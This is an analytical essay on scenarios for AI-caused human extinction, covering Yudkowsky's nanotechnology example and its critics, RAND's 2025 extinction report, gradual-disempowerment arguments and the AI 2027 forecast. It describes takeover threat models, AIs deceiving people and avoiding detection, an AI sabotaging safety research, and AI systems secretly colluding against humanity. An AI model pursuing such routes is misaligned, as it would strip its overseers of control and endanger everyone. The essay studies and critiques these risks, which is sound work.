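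The air conditioner example fits awkwardly with the chess example. People can be confident about the chess result because they know the rules, but the air conditioner is meant to show that they don't know all the rules of the physical world. Undiscovered laws could give a more intelligent side new options, but they could also rule out things it would like to do. An 11th-century alchemist might have expected people a thousand years wiser to turn lead into gold cheaply. So the air conditioner is a good reason to expect surprises, but a weaker reason to expect one for every task.

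Anderson had asked what an AI system could do, but both comparisons explain only why nobody can say what it would do. Saying that winning moves would be hard to predict doesn't answer someone who doubts that any exist. A plainer answer would have started with things people already do. Criminals lock hospitals out of their computers and demand a ransom, and an electricity company can cut off a house through its smart meter. A system that took over enough connected devices could use them to force people to obey it. Killing everyone while keeping the power stations and chip factories running is much harder, and would probably take a great many robots.

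In his Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky briefly covers the argument about superintelligence and new technology, then argues that AI systems no smarter than people could still defeat humanity if they came to rival it in numbers and resources. A reader can question how many copies the available computers could run, and who would let the AIs have the money, without predicting what a superior mind would do.

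### The nanotechnology example

Yudkowsky had been using a more specific example for about ten years. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes an early version, in which a superintelligence works out how to predict the shapes of proteins. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and has the results mixed to produce a crude machine for building molecules. That machine builds a better one, and so on.

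The scenario in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 post, ends with "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight, copy themselves out of elements in the air, spread on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky presented this as a lower bound, meaning that a superintelligence would find a method at least as good.

Critics used to doubt the first step, but that objection lost most of its force in 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. The evidence for the last step is weaker. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the blogger titotal (2023) reviewed scientists' attempts to build things this way. titotal is a computational physicist who simulates matter at this scale but does not specialize in this technique.

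In chemistry, diamondoids are molecules made of strong, stiff cages of carbon. From the early 2000s, a small group of researchers hoped to build with such materials by using a tool to pick up carbon atoms and place them on a diamond surface. A tool can't grip anything at this scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with its load and then break the bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and ripping your hand away.

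The group simulated a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms. It failed to leave the pair behind in four out of five attempts. Two loaded tools could also fuse if they met, which made them useless. A later paper reported success every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this strange because the atoms would have to settle in the less stable of two positions.

Only one experimental team joined the project. Its leader, the physicist Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, told titotal that the team spent ten months on diamond and got no more than a few poor images of its surface. They then switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with. The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing even a few carbon atoms on diamond, although its plan had called for factories on the market by 2030. titotal guesses that factories of this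 kind are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. In 1999 Yudkowsky had guessed that they would arrive by 2010.

Such machines could use materials other than diamond. *Grey goo is unlikely* considers other ways tiny self-copying machines might be better than living things, and finds problems with them too. A machine that small can't keep one part much hotter than the rest, as a 3D printer does. A machine made largely of a rare element would have trouble finding enough of it to copy itself, just as algae already run short of iron.

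A decade of human failure doesn't show what a superintelligence could do. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, replied under titotal's post that the question was whether a million superintelligences could work it out within a few years. He guessed a 50% chance of some extremely powerful tiny factory, but only about a 5% chance that it would be diamondoid. titotal gave at most a 10% chance that a diamondoid version was possible even in principle, but more than a 95% chance that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria was possible in some material.

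Kokotajlo and titotal agreed about much of the physics but disagreed about how fast AI systems could do experiments. titotal pointed out that a program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, whereas in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and find out why the last attempt failed. Kokotajlo thought that a million superintelligences with an obedient nation of human helpers could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. titotal answered that some of the helpers would warn someone. There is also a circularity in the scenario, because if the systems need to control a country before they can build the weapon, they can't have used the weapon to gain that control.

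Kokotajlo admitted that their numbers were guesses. But they had ended up arguing about how long it takes to build a laboratory and whether a nation can keep a secret. These questions were more specific than anything discussed on stage at TED, and there is evidence about both.

Yudkowsky joined in that November, writing that he had mostly switched to "covalently bonded" bacteria because "diamondoid" made people panic that there was no known way to build with diamond. Ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so a chemist has less to check in the new phrase.

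### What a failed route shows

Commenters on the LessWrong version argued about whether the critique weakened the larger claim. One imagined Alice, who says ten times that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, Alice says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The commenter thought that Alice may be right, but that the listener should trust her a little less. Another commenter replied that the real prediction had been sabotage, and that exploding boilers were only an answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship.

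How far the listener's estimate should fall depends on how good the example was supposed to be. Suppose a listener gives an even chance that a superintelligence would have some workable way to defeat humanity. The speaker knows the subject well, so if a way exists, the speaker's best example has a 70% chance of surviving an expert's examination. If no way exists, a bad example still has a 20% chance of slipping through. The example fails. The listener's estimate should drop to

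(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8),

or about 27%. If the speaker is an amateur whose example would survive only 30% of the time even if a way existed, the estimate drops only to about 47%. Small drops add up, though. If ten such examples failed independently, the estimate would fall to about 21%.

Kokotajlo's defence is in effect that Yudkowsky was the amateur. Somebody in the 19th century could have correctly predicted heavier-than-air flight but been wrong about how to build the aircraft. That is a fair defence of a guess made in passing, but Yudkowsky used this example for years and presented it as a lower bound, which has to be achievable. If nobody can build the machines, their imagined powers don't show the minimum a superintelligence could do. The failure should therefore weaken the claim somewhat, though less than if the whole case had depended on diamond.

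Refuting one route leaves the claim standing if the speaker's reasons never depended on that route and the other routes don't need the step that failed. titotal's objection about diamond weakens the claim very little. The objection about slow experiments weakens it more, because a new virus or a new kind of robot also needs testing. Neither does much against routes that use existing tools, such as ransom or bribery. titotal didn't claim otherwise, and told a critic under *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* that the post examined one method and was never meant to debunk AI risk as a whole.

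The same reply makes the claim untestable if no number of failed examples would lower the speaker's estimate. That speaker can't count a successful example as support either. If an example's success would raise the estimate, its failure has to lower it, or the current estimate is too low. A speaker can avoid this problem by saying beforehand what would count against the claim. One possibility is that AI systems get far ahead of people in scientific theory but, years later, still hardly speed up laboratory work. That would make many related routes less plausible at once.

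### Other reasons to leave out the details

A speaker may also distrust the listener's sense of what is realistic. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that if people learn which futures are plausible largely from films, television and novels, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories. He calls this good-story bias. He implies that films rarely show humanity suddenly dying out, with no warning and nobody to take its place, and says this would be no fun to watch. But he thinks it may be much more probable than an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes fight off. Yudkowsky similarly told his TED audience not to expect marching robots with glowing red eyes.

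Bostrom supposes the bias exists but doesn't measure it. If it does exist, it should make people underestimate the chance of a quiet, sudden end, and a speaker who adds a chase or a battle to hold the audience would reinforce it. But a machine that turns on its makers is also one of the most familiar plots in fiction. By Bostrom's reasoning, films may make an AI takeover seem more plausible too, and a listener should perhaps shift some probability towards duller dangers.

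Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), answered an online question about why so few people had written concrete accounts of how AI leads to an existential catastrophe. He guessed that writers retreat to vaguer stories because they know anything concrete is almost certain to be wrong. He added that the work is slow and hard, and that it isn't clear what anyone would do with the result. Many of the people most interested in the future, he said, also expect AI to improve so quickly that they don't see much to describe.

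He added that any detailed story written in a reasonable time will look obviously wrong to somebody with the right background. Writing for that reader is demoralising, especially when other people will treat the error as a refutation of the writer's whole view. This is roughly what happened with the diamondoid bacteria two years after Yudkowsky began using the phrase. Christiano's guesses explain the shortage of stories well, but the shortage also leaves chemists and other experts with fewer stories to correct.

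Some people also withhold details because they think sharing them would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter said that highly engineered bacteria could kill everyone without any diamond, but that explaining which kind would be a serious hazard. Another joked that he knew how to stop any engineered bacteria, but couldn't reveal that either. He had a point, since nobody can check a claim whose details are withheld, but the worry is also reasonable, because nobody should publish instructions for making a plague to win an argument. A third commenter suggested showing the details privately to a sceptic whom both sides trusted, so that at least someone could check them.

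### The story in the 2025 book

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Despite these reasons for leaving out detail, they gave one of its three parts, "One Extinction Scenario", to a single story that ends in extinction. A company called Galvanic trains a model called Sable and sets it to work on a large collection of mathematical problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of English. It explores many ways to gain power, then releases a highly contagious virus that seems mild, and a pandemic follows in several waves.

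In *Why did you pick this setup?* on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that some people find the danger more real once they have vividly imagined one path to catastrophe. They set the story in the near future because that was easier to write, and they don't claim that events will happen that soon. They expect the real future to be stranger than the story and full of details that no reader would believe, so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

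In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their scenario isn't a prediction, and that a few choices, each plausible by itself, soon make any particular path very unlikely. They still consider the ending an "easy call" because they think almost all paths lead to it. They sketch other beginnings, including one in which progress stalls for a decade and one in which people patch each problem as it appears, until AI systems can push humanity aside. They say that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, but that they had no room for them.

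A hundred stories would help less than this suggests if the same two people wrote them all. Every story would share the writers' assumptions about what AI systems want and how much cleverness can achieve, so similar endings would mostly reflect those assumptions. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this, since they write that their case depends on the arguments in the first part of the book.

Reviewers mostly read the story as an illustration. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander calls it a "specific sci-fi story" with "appropriate caveats", and The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls it a "sci-fi parable". Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, is much harsher, complaining in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a book with such a title should be full of evidence but instead offers vague theory, parables and a long piece of fiction. That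 is a reasonable complaint about anyone who was convinced by the Sable story, but a criticism of the book's argument has to address the first part, where Yudkowsky and Soares say they make it.

*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to a review by Clara Collier, points out that Sable can't improve itself much until late in the story. If the earlier steps are believable, the story shows that a catastrophe doesn't require an AI to rapidly redesign itself into something vastly cleverer. Many critics think the fear of AI depends on such a leap.

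The YouTube channel AI in Context later retold the story in a 40-minute video. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video cuts several plot points for simplicity and makes Sable more like existing systems, because the book gives it abilities those systems lacked. Changes like these make the story easier to believe. They can also usefully test which details matter, if whoever makes them is willing to let the ending change.

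Yudkowsky and Soares invite unconvinced readers to write an equally detailed story about how everything goes. Wack made the same demand of colleagues who expected the oil to keep flowing. Yudkowsky and Soares find that the optimistic stories make AI systems either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. A sceptic will answer that how easy the systems are to align and how powerful they would be are the two points in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in chapter 6 of their book that the systems would not be powerless. *Resources for Chapter 6* lists the chapter's topics, including Anderson's question of how an AI stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone.

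## RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares call extinction an easy prediction. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, where Kahn had once worked, started from the opposite expectation. In May 2025, four months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, they published a report on whether anybody could describe a convincing way for AI to kill every human being. Vermeer, who proposed the project, recalls in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seemed more real to him than AI doom, and that the team had to set aside its scepticism.

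*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* starts from the hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". The RAND team reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool an AI might use to kill everyone. One good scenario would refute this hypothesis, but the team set a demanding standard. A global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count if some people survived.

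### Why the team asked only whether AI could succeed

Vermeer's team asked whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried. They left aside whether one would try, so they didn't have to guess the goals of systems nobody has built. An analyst can count the world's warheads, or estimate how much farmland their fallout could reach, without knowing those goals.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that warns the public about such dangers, criticised most of the report a month later in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. But it approved of this choice. It argued that a system able to take control from humanity is dangerous whether its own goals are wrong or a malicious person directs it, so it makes sense to start by studying what the system could do.

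The team also distrusted probability estimates. Forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 between 0 and 10%, and Vermeer doubted that such figures help anyone make policy or reduce the risk. An official who hears "3%" still doesn't know whether to spend money on disease surveillance or on nuclear command systems. The evidence behind any such number is thin. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review of the possible causes, describes deep uncertainty and problems of method throughout the subject, not only for AI. So the team picked three dangers that people commonly think could end humanity and worked out how an AI might use each one.

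### Nuclear war

The nuclear scenario depends on whether an AI could get the weapons launched and whether launching them would be enough to cause extinction. The team considered three ways an AI could bring about a launch, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes, quoting the report. A government might give AI a part in the decision to launch. An AI might deceive the people who make that decision, either with propaganda about an enemy or with false technical data. Or it might break into the control systems itself. The team thought that strict safeguards ruled out such a break-in "at present", and the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) kept that qualification when it cited the report.

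For the second question, the team supposed that an AI could launch all the world's nuclear weapons. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, too few to hit people directly everywhere they live or to contaminate all usable farmland. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Vermeer expects that some people would survive and might rebuild.

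The comparison with the dinosaurs isn't decisive, because less ash might still be enough to kill everyone. In October 2026 an expert commission convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* said nuclear conflict had "extinction potential" this century, though it considered the likelihood low. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission pointed to famine, which would reach countries far from the fighting. The two judgements are compatible if the commission means that extinction is possible and RAND means that it is unlikely, though each on its own gives a very different impression of the danger.

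The team's finding also depends on the size of today's arsenals. A commenter on the forum post *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* agrees that current weapons would very probably leave survivors, but notes that countries had more than 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. The commenter estimates the full cost of a warhead on an intercontinental missile at $50–100 million, so one year of US military spending at the time of the comment, $700 billion, would buy between 7,000 and 14,000. An AI that provoked a long arms race before starting a war would have more weapons to use than the one in RAND's scenario.

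### Disease

The team took pandemics more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors out of 8 billion, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million.

Vermeer's team concluded that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that came close to this, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The harder problem is reaching everybody. If the disease killed everyone who caught it but one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8 million people would survive. Communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to find them and kill them some other way. By then, most of the people who keep the power stations and computers running would be dead,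 and the AI might stop working before it finished. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

Whether 800,000 survivors would be enough depends partly on where they were. If one person in 10,000 survived everywhere, a town of 20,000 would have two survivors, who would first need to find other people. If the survivors were the entire populations of some islands and mountain valleys, they would still have their families, tools and farms. The forum analysis *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* considers a disaster that leaves 800,000 people with ruined infrastructure and a temporarily altered climate. It judges that extinction would still be fairly unlikely, because the survivors could go back to traditional farming. RAND's report is less confident and warns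 that so small a population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### Heating the planet

The third scenario seems to have surprised the team most, given its effect on their hypothesis. They thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable.

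This is less than the weight of the plastic that factories produce each year. But plastic is one of the world's largest industries, and an AI would have to organise an operation on a similar scale without the inspectors who monitor such gases finding out. Even so, the team called the scenario a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they added that it was unclear how AI would help to bring it about.

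### The four capabilities

From the three scenarios, the team drew up a list of what an AI would need to cause human extinction:

- It has the objective of causing extinction.
- It can control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants or the means of launching missiles.
- It can persuade or deceive people into helping, and avoid detection for long enough to succeed.
- It can keep going after the people who maintain it are dead.

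The team thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to, because companies are already trying to make AI more autonomous and have seen systems with some capacity for scheming.

The same list can serve as a set of warning signs, though some would mean more than others. Deception would be a weaker sign, because it has many uses and a deceptive system may be far from able to harm everyone. Robots that could repair power stations and chip factories without human help would be a much more specific sign, because until they exist, an AI that killed its technicians would soon lose its power supply. Governments could also watch for AI entering the chain of decisions that leads to a nuclear launch, since they control that chain themselves.

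People worried about misalignment are more likely to reject the first item on the list than any other, because few of them expect an AI to want extinction for its own sake. In Yudkowsky's account, extinction would be a side effect or a precaution against rivals. The RAND team had in effect already answered this objection by arguing that none of its three scenarios could happen by accident. This argument is convincing for a plague or a nuclear attack. The last survivors would be very hard to reach and would pose little threat, so only an attacker who wanted everyone dead would hunt them down.

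### What finding a route proves, and what failing to find one proves

One workable route to extinction would refute the claim that AI could never cause it, but wouldn't show that it is likely. The team's greenhouse scenario is about half of such a route. It identifies a tool that could cause extinction but includes little about how an AI would come to use it, so it would work equally well as a warning about a hostile government. How far the scenario refutes the hypothesis depends on how much detail is needed to meet the word "conclusively". Vermeer's summary, which both sides in the dispute can quote, is that extinction would be very hard for an AI to achieve, though "not completely out of the realm of possibility".

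Some of the scenarios fall short of extinction because the tool itself is too limited. If 12,000 warheads can't kill everyone, a superintelligence couldn't kill everyone with them either, unless it built more. Others fail because of conditions in 2025, when nuclear safeguards were strict, robots were clumsy and computers needed human technicians. Those findings hold only as long as the conditions do, and many AI companies are working to change the last two.

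The Observatory accused the team of trying to predict the thoughts and actions of something much cleverer than themselves. This is unfair, since the team asked what the tools could do in anyone's hands. It is harder to answer the complaint that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. Three failures are little evidence about a fourth method unless it would fail for the same reason. The team did have one general reason to expect that, since people are scattered and adapt, which would hinder almost any weapon. One commenter on the Observatory's reply pointed out that even a superhuman system has a limited set of tools, and that critics of the report could start by naming one that works.

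Testing each method separately may make extinction look harder than it is. The team acknowledged that a capable attacker would probably combine several, for example by firing nuclear weapons at places that a disease had missed. Suppose three disasters each killed 99% of the people still alive. After the first, 80 million of 8 billion would remain, then 800,000, then 8,000. This calculation is only right if people who survive one disaster are no more likely than others to survive the next, which is doubtful. A remote island with few visitors and no targets might escape both the disease and the missiles.

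Another commenter proposed asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill at most, and then asking them to improve the plan. This could be useful because someone who stops at a million doubts a different step from someone who stops at 7 billion. It could also produce the inflated confidence that Tetlock found in his scenario exercises, since the sceptics are asked only for ways to kill more people and never how the victims would respond.

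Part of the report's policy advice goes further than its method allows. Vermeer rejects stopping AI development as a precaution, arguing that people value its benefits highly and shouldn't give them up to avoid a "highly uncertain" catastrophe. He may be right, but weighing benefits against a catastrophe requires some idea of how likely the catastrophe is, and his team chose not to estimate that. His other recommendations follow more directly from the work. Fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the worst greenhouse gases and better surveillance for new diseases would each make one of the three tools less dangerous, whether an AI or a person used it. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

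### Control first, killing later

The Observatory's main argument is that the team tested the wrong step. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. They take control by killing or disabling enough people to end resistance. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million inhabitants. The Netherlands then surrendered. An AI that took control this way could cause extinction later "by any means and over any timespan".

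If this is right, it removes several of the obstacles RAND found. An AI in control of the world would no longer have to hide. It could keep human technicians at work until it had robots to replace them, and it could spend a century searching for the last inhabited island. The Observatory added, in reply to a commenter, that such an AI could order one part of the population to kill another, and that past genocides needed little technology.

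Rotterdam is weaker evidence than it looks. The Dutch had already been fighting a German invasion for several days, and German soldiers were there to occupy the country. The same death rate applied to the whole world gives about a million deaths. Covid-19 killed several times as many people without making any country surrender, because there was no enemy to demand or accept a surrender. An AI would need to be able to make credible threats, give orders and punish disobedience in every country at once. The Dutch also got their country back after five years with the help of armies from places Germany had not conquered, whereas a permanent loss of control would mean that no such places were left.

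The Observatory suggests that an AI could manipulate people through the media, or steal money and hire them, but it develops neither idea. Commenters objected that it had changed the question and offered no concrete example. Both objections are partly fair. RAND set out to study extinction, and the Observatory described a route to a different outcome. But a report about extinction should consider whether some earlier event would make extinction easy, and the RAND team's article doesn't. The Observatory concedes that the scenario is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it.

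The reply therefore moves the dispute to Carlsmith's fifth premise, whether AI systems could permanently take power from nearly all of humanity. RAND's first condition still applies, because an AI that had already taken power would need a reason to kill people who could no longer oppose it. Redwood Research guesses that extinction follows only about a quarter of takeovers.

### Catastrophes without an attack

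RAND and the Observatory both imagine an AI that acts against humanity at some definite time. Some researchers expect something slower. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND says in its *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024) that he worries less about a sudden event than about a "slow-moving catastrophe", in which harms that have already begun gradually weaken institutions and people's control over their lives. He doesn't think such a catastrophe requires superintelligence.

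Christiano had described a way this could happen in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 forum post. It is easier to train an AI system to improve something people can measure than to give them what they really want. A system trained to reduce reported crimes might do so by making crimes harder to report, and one trained to raise a company's profit can do so by misleading customers or influencing regulators. While the systems are weak, people notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems improve, they also get better at satisfying the new measures, until human judgement has little influence over where society is going, even though the measured numbers may look excellent throughout.

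The second half of Christiano's post describes a sudden event. Some systems learn to seek influence because it helps them do well in training, and they behave well as long as misbehaving would make them lose that influence. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack causes many of them to fail at once. This is disastrous only because years of earlier decisions have left people too dependent on the systems to recover.

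In a 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a catastrophe with no moment of attack. "Multipolar" means that many companies and systems share power and none dominates. In his scenario, some companies automate their management and begin to outperform the others, which then have to do the same. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, faster than directors or regulators can understand. For a while people enjoy cheap goods and rising share prices. But the companies collectively work to increase production, and eventually they use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and breathable air. By the time people agree that this is happening, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

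Critch's story doesn't require any system to want people dead. Stopping one company wouldn't change the ending, since a competitor would take over its business. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Critch co-wrote, had already argued that AI doesn't have to reach human level to threaten humanity's existence.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains why the usual ways of correcting such problems might stop working. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and a culture needs people to pass it on. People therefore have influence even where they can't vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI systems do most of the work, governments and companies will need people much less. Each change can also speed up the others, for instance if companies that no longer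 employ many people use their wealth to lobby for favorable laws. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a preprint about a much more abrupt danger, reports that Kulveit and colleagues consider this gradual loss of influence more likely than a sudden takeover.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event such as a superintelligence takeover causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions build up. Her accumulative scenario ends in collapse, Critch's ends in extinction, and the one from Kulveit and colleagues may leave people alive and comfortable but permanently without power.

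### What a single mechanism leaves out

A listener who asks "how exactly would it kill us?" is asking for an attacker and a weapon. Critch's story has neither, so it fails that test whether or not it could happen. The story also fails RAND's test, because none of its companies aims to cause extinction. None needs to deceive anyone either, since people can see what is happening and still be unable to stop it.

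RAND's team said that nobody could heat the Earth enough by accident, because greenhouse gas production on that scale would have to escape human observers. The team assumed that people who noticed could stop it, but in Critch's story they can't. RAND's finding that industry is physically capable of making the planet uninhabitable with these gases therefore gives his ending some support. It doesn't show that automated companies would produce the gases, or that people would lose the power to close a factory.

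Asking for one mechanism also gives the wrong answer when AI makes some other disaster more likely. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) gives the example of an AI arms race between two nuclear powers, which could increase the chance that one of them strikes first. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and AI raises it to 1%. Over fifty years, the chance of a war rises from about 22% to about 39%. These figures are only an illustration, but they show how AI could be responsible for a large part of the danger even if no AI launched a missile and historians blamed the war on a border dispute.

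The slow routes are also hard to judge one step at a time. If a bank lets a system approve loans, or a ministry lets one draft its regulations, a listener can reasonably say that this step won't destroy civilisation, and can say the same about each of the next thousand steps. A critic can refute a story like Sable's by finding one step that fails. In a slow scenario, many steps could fail without changing the ending, because other companies and ministries are doing the same things.

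Slow routes to extinction can involve obvious harms. One possibility Broad and Metz raise in *AI could possibly end humanity* (September 2026) is an AI that gradually hoards the world's economic resources and leaves people without food, housing or medicine. It is obvious how this would kill people, but we would still need an explanation of why they would let it continue.

### Whether anyone can test a slow scenario

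Sceptics can fairly object that the slow accounts are much harder to check than RAND's. A physicist can work out whether 12,000 warheads would contaminate the world's farmland, but no similar calculation shows how much influence people can lose before they can't recover it. A believer can call falling wages the beginning of disempowerment, or say of rising wages that the decline hasn't started yet. People have also complained for centuries that markets, machines or bureaucracies were slipping out of human control, yet most of their descendants have lived longer and richer lives.

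The weakest part of the case is the claim that the change would be permanent. Jonathan Welburn, who spoke at the same event as Boudreaux, described a worst case in which the owners of capital hold all the new technology, wealth and decision-making power. He thought this could do harm for generations but would be temporary, and that people could still choose policies to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues' case depends on people being unable to reverse the change later. They argue that people would have lost the bargaining power they used to reverse such changes in the past.

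That claim can be partly tested now. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on taxpayers, and many of them allow their citizens few political rights. Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. This is encouraging for countries that are already democracies when AI arrives. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so it has never been in the situation that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

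Critch's account predicts that companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that hand management to AI. If they do just as well, competition won't force other companies to hand over management, and the scenario fails at an early step. If they steadily lose customers, the first step looks sound, though the later ones would still need their own evidence. Researchers could also track how often managers overrule an AI system's advice and what happens to those who do.

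Moon, the co-author of RAND's extinction report, has since worked on more general measurements. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, derives three indicators of risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems. Ecology is a sensible source for them because ecologists often study species that decline without any predator trying to destroy them. The three indicators illustrate a method, and nobody yet knows how well they would predict a loss of human influence. To be useful, they would have to change while people still had enough influence to act on the warning.

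## AI 2027, a scenario with dates

Slow scenarios such as Christiano's are hard to test partly because they have no timeline. Daniel Kokotajlo remarked in 2021 that Christiano's stories contained no dates, durations or numbers, and he wrote his own year-by-year story, *What 2026 looks like*. He later joined OpenAI, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) dates almost every step on a path from unreliable coding assistants to human extinction in 2030. It came out in April 2025, so events have already tested the first part.

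### How the authors wrote it

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the scenario's events, and Scott Alexander rewrote them as a story. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), the group spent nearly a year refining hundreds of predictions before bringing Alexander in. They extrapolated trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems, and on comments from more than 100 people.

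According to the notes to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the authors described the months up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote that down, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. Kokotajlo had used a similar method in 2021 because most storytellers choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it, whereas in reality, earlier events lead to later ones.

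Writing forwards makes it harder to slip in a conclusion, but it doesn't make the ending the most likely outcome. Suppose a government has a 40% chance of choosing a policy that leads to catastrophe, and a 30% chance of choosing each of two policies that turn out well. A writer who always follows the most likely course will write a catastrophe, even though a good outcome has a 60% chance. The research on the simulation heuristic also suggests that spending months imagining one future may make it feel more probable.

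The first version of AI 2027 ended in human extinction. To show a more hopeful outcome as well, the authors wrote a second ending that starts from the same point in October 2027. They decided first that humans would stay in control, then asked what would be most likely to lead there. They don't recommend either ending as a plan, though they think slowing down is a better choice than racing.

### From coding agents to extinction

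The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose models, Agent-1 to Agent-5, each help build the next. Its main Chinese rival is DeepCent. The table covers the version in which the two companies race, and its last column is a rough classification based on the authors' notes.

| Date | Step | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents do useful coding and research but often fail | Measured trends |
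| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster | Measured trends |
| February 2027 | China steals Agent-2 | Judgement |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human | Model |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 beats any human at AI research and makes a year of progress each week | Model |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 turns out to have goals of its own and to be sabotaging safety research | Judgement |
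| October 2027 | The public finds out, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 | Judgement |
| Late 2027 | Agent-5, which Agent-4 has designed to serve Agent-4, becomes a trusted adviser to the government | Judgement |
| 2028–2029 | American and Chinese AI systems run a military build-up, then secretly agree on a joint successor | Judgement |
| Mid-2030 | The successor, Consensus-1, kills everyone | Judgement |

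For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extrapolates existing trends in a straight line, and its authors consider this part much better grounded than the rest. Their forecast of a superhuman coder in March 2027 comes from a model that starts with METR's measurements of AI systems' time horizon, which is the length of coding task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. If the trend kept speeding up, systems in March 2027 would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person years. The authors then allowed for the gap between METR's test tasks and real work. They say they are very unsure how long a time horizon a superhuman coder would need.

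To forecast the rest of 2027, the authors estimated how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that by the speed-up they expected from AI. If people would need five years and AI makes research 20 times faster, the step takes three months. They also estimated the speed-up, taking into account what might limit it. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person, yet its algorithms improve only four times faster, because research needs more than coding. The climb from a good research engineer to superintelligence takes about a year in the story, but the authors thought it could plausibly go five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

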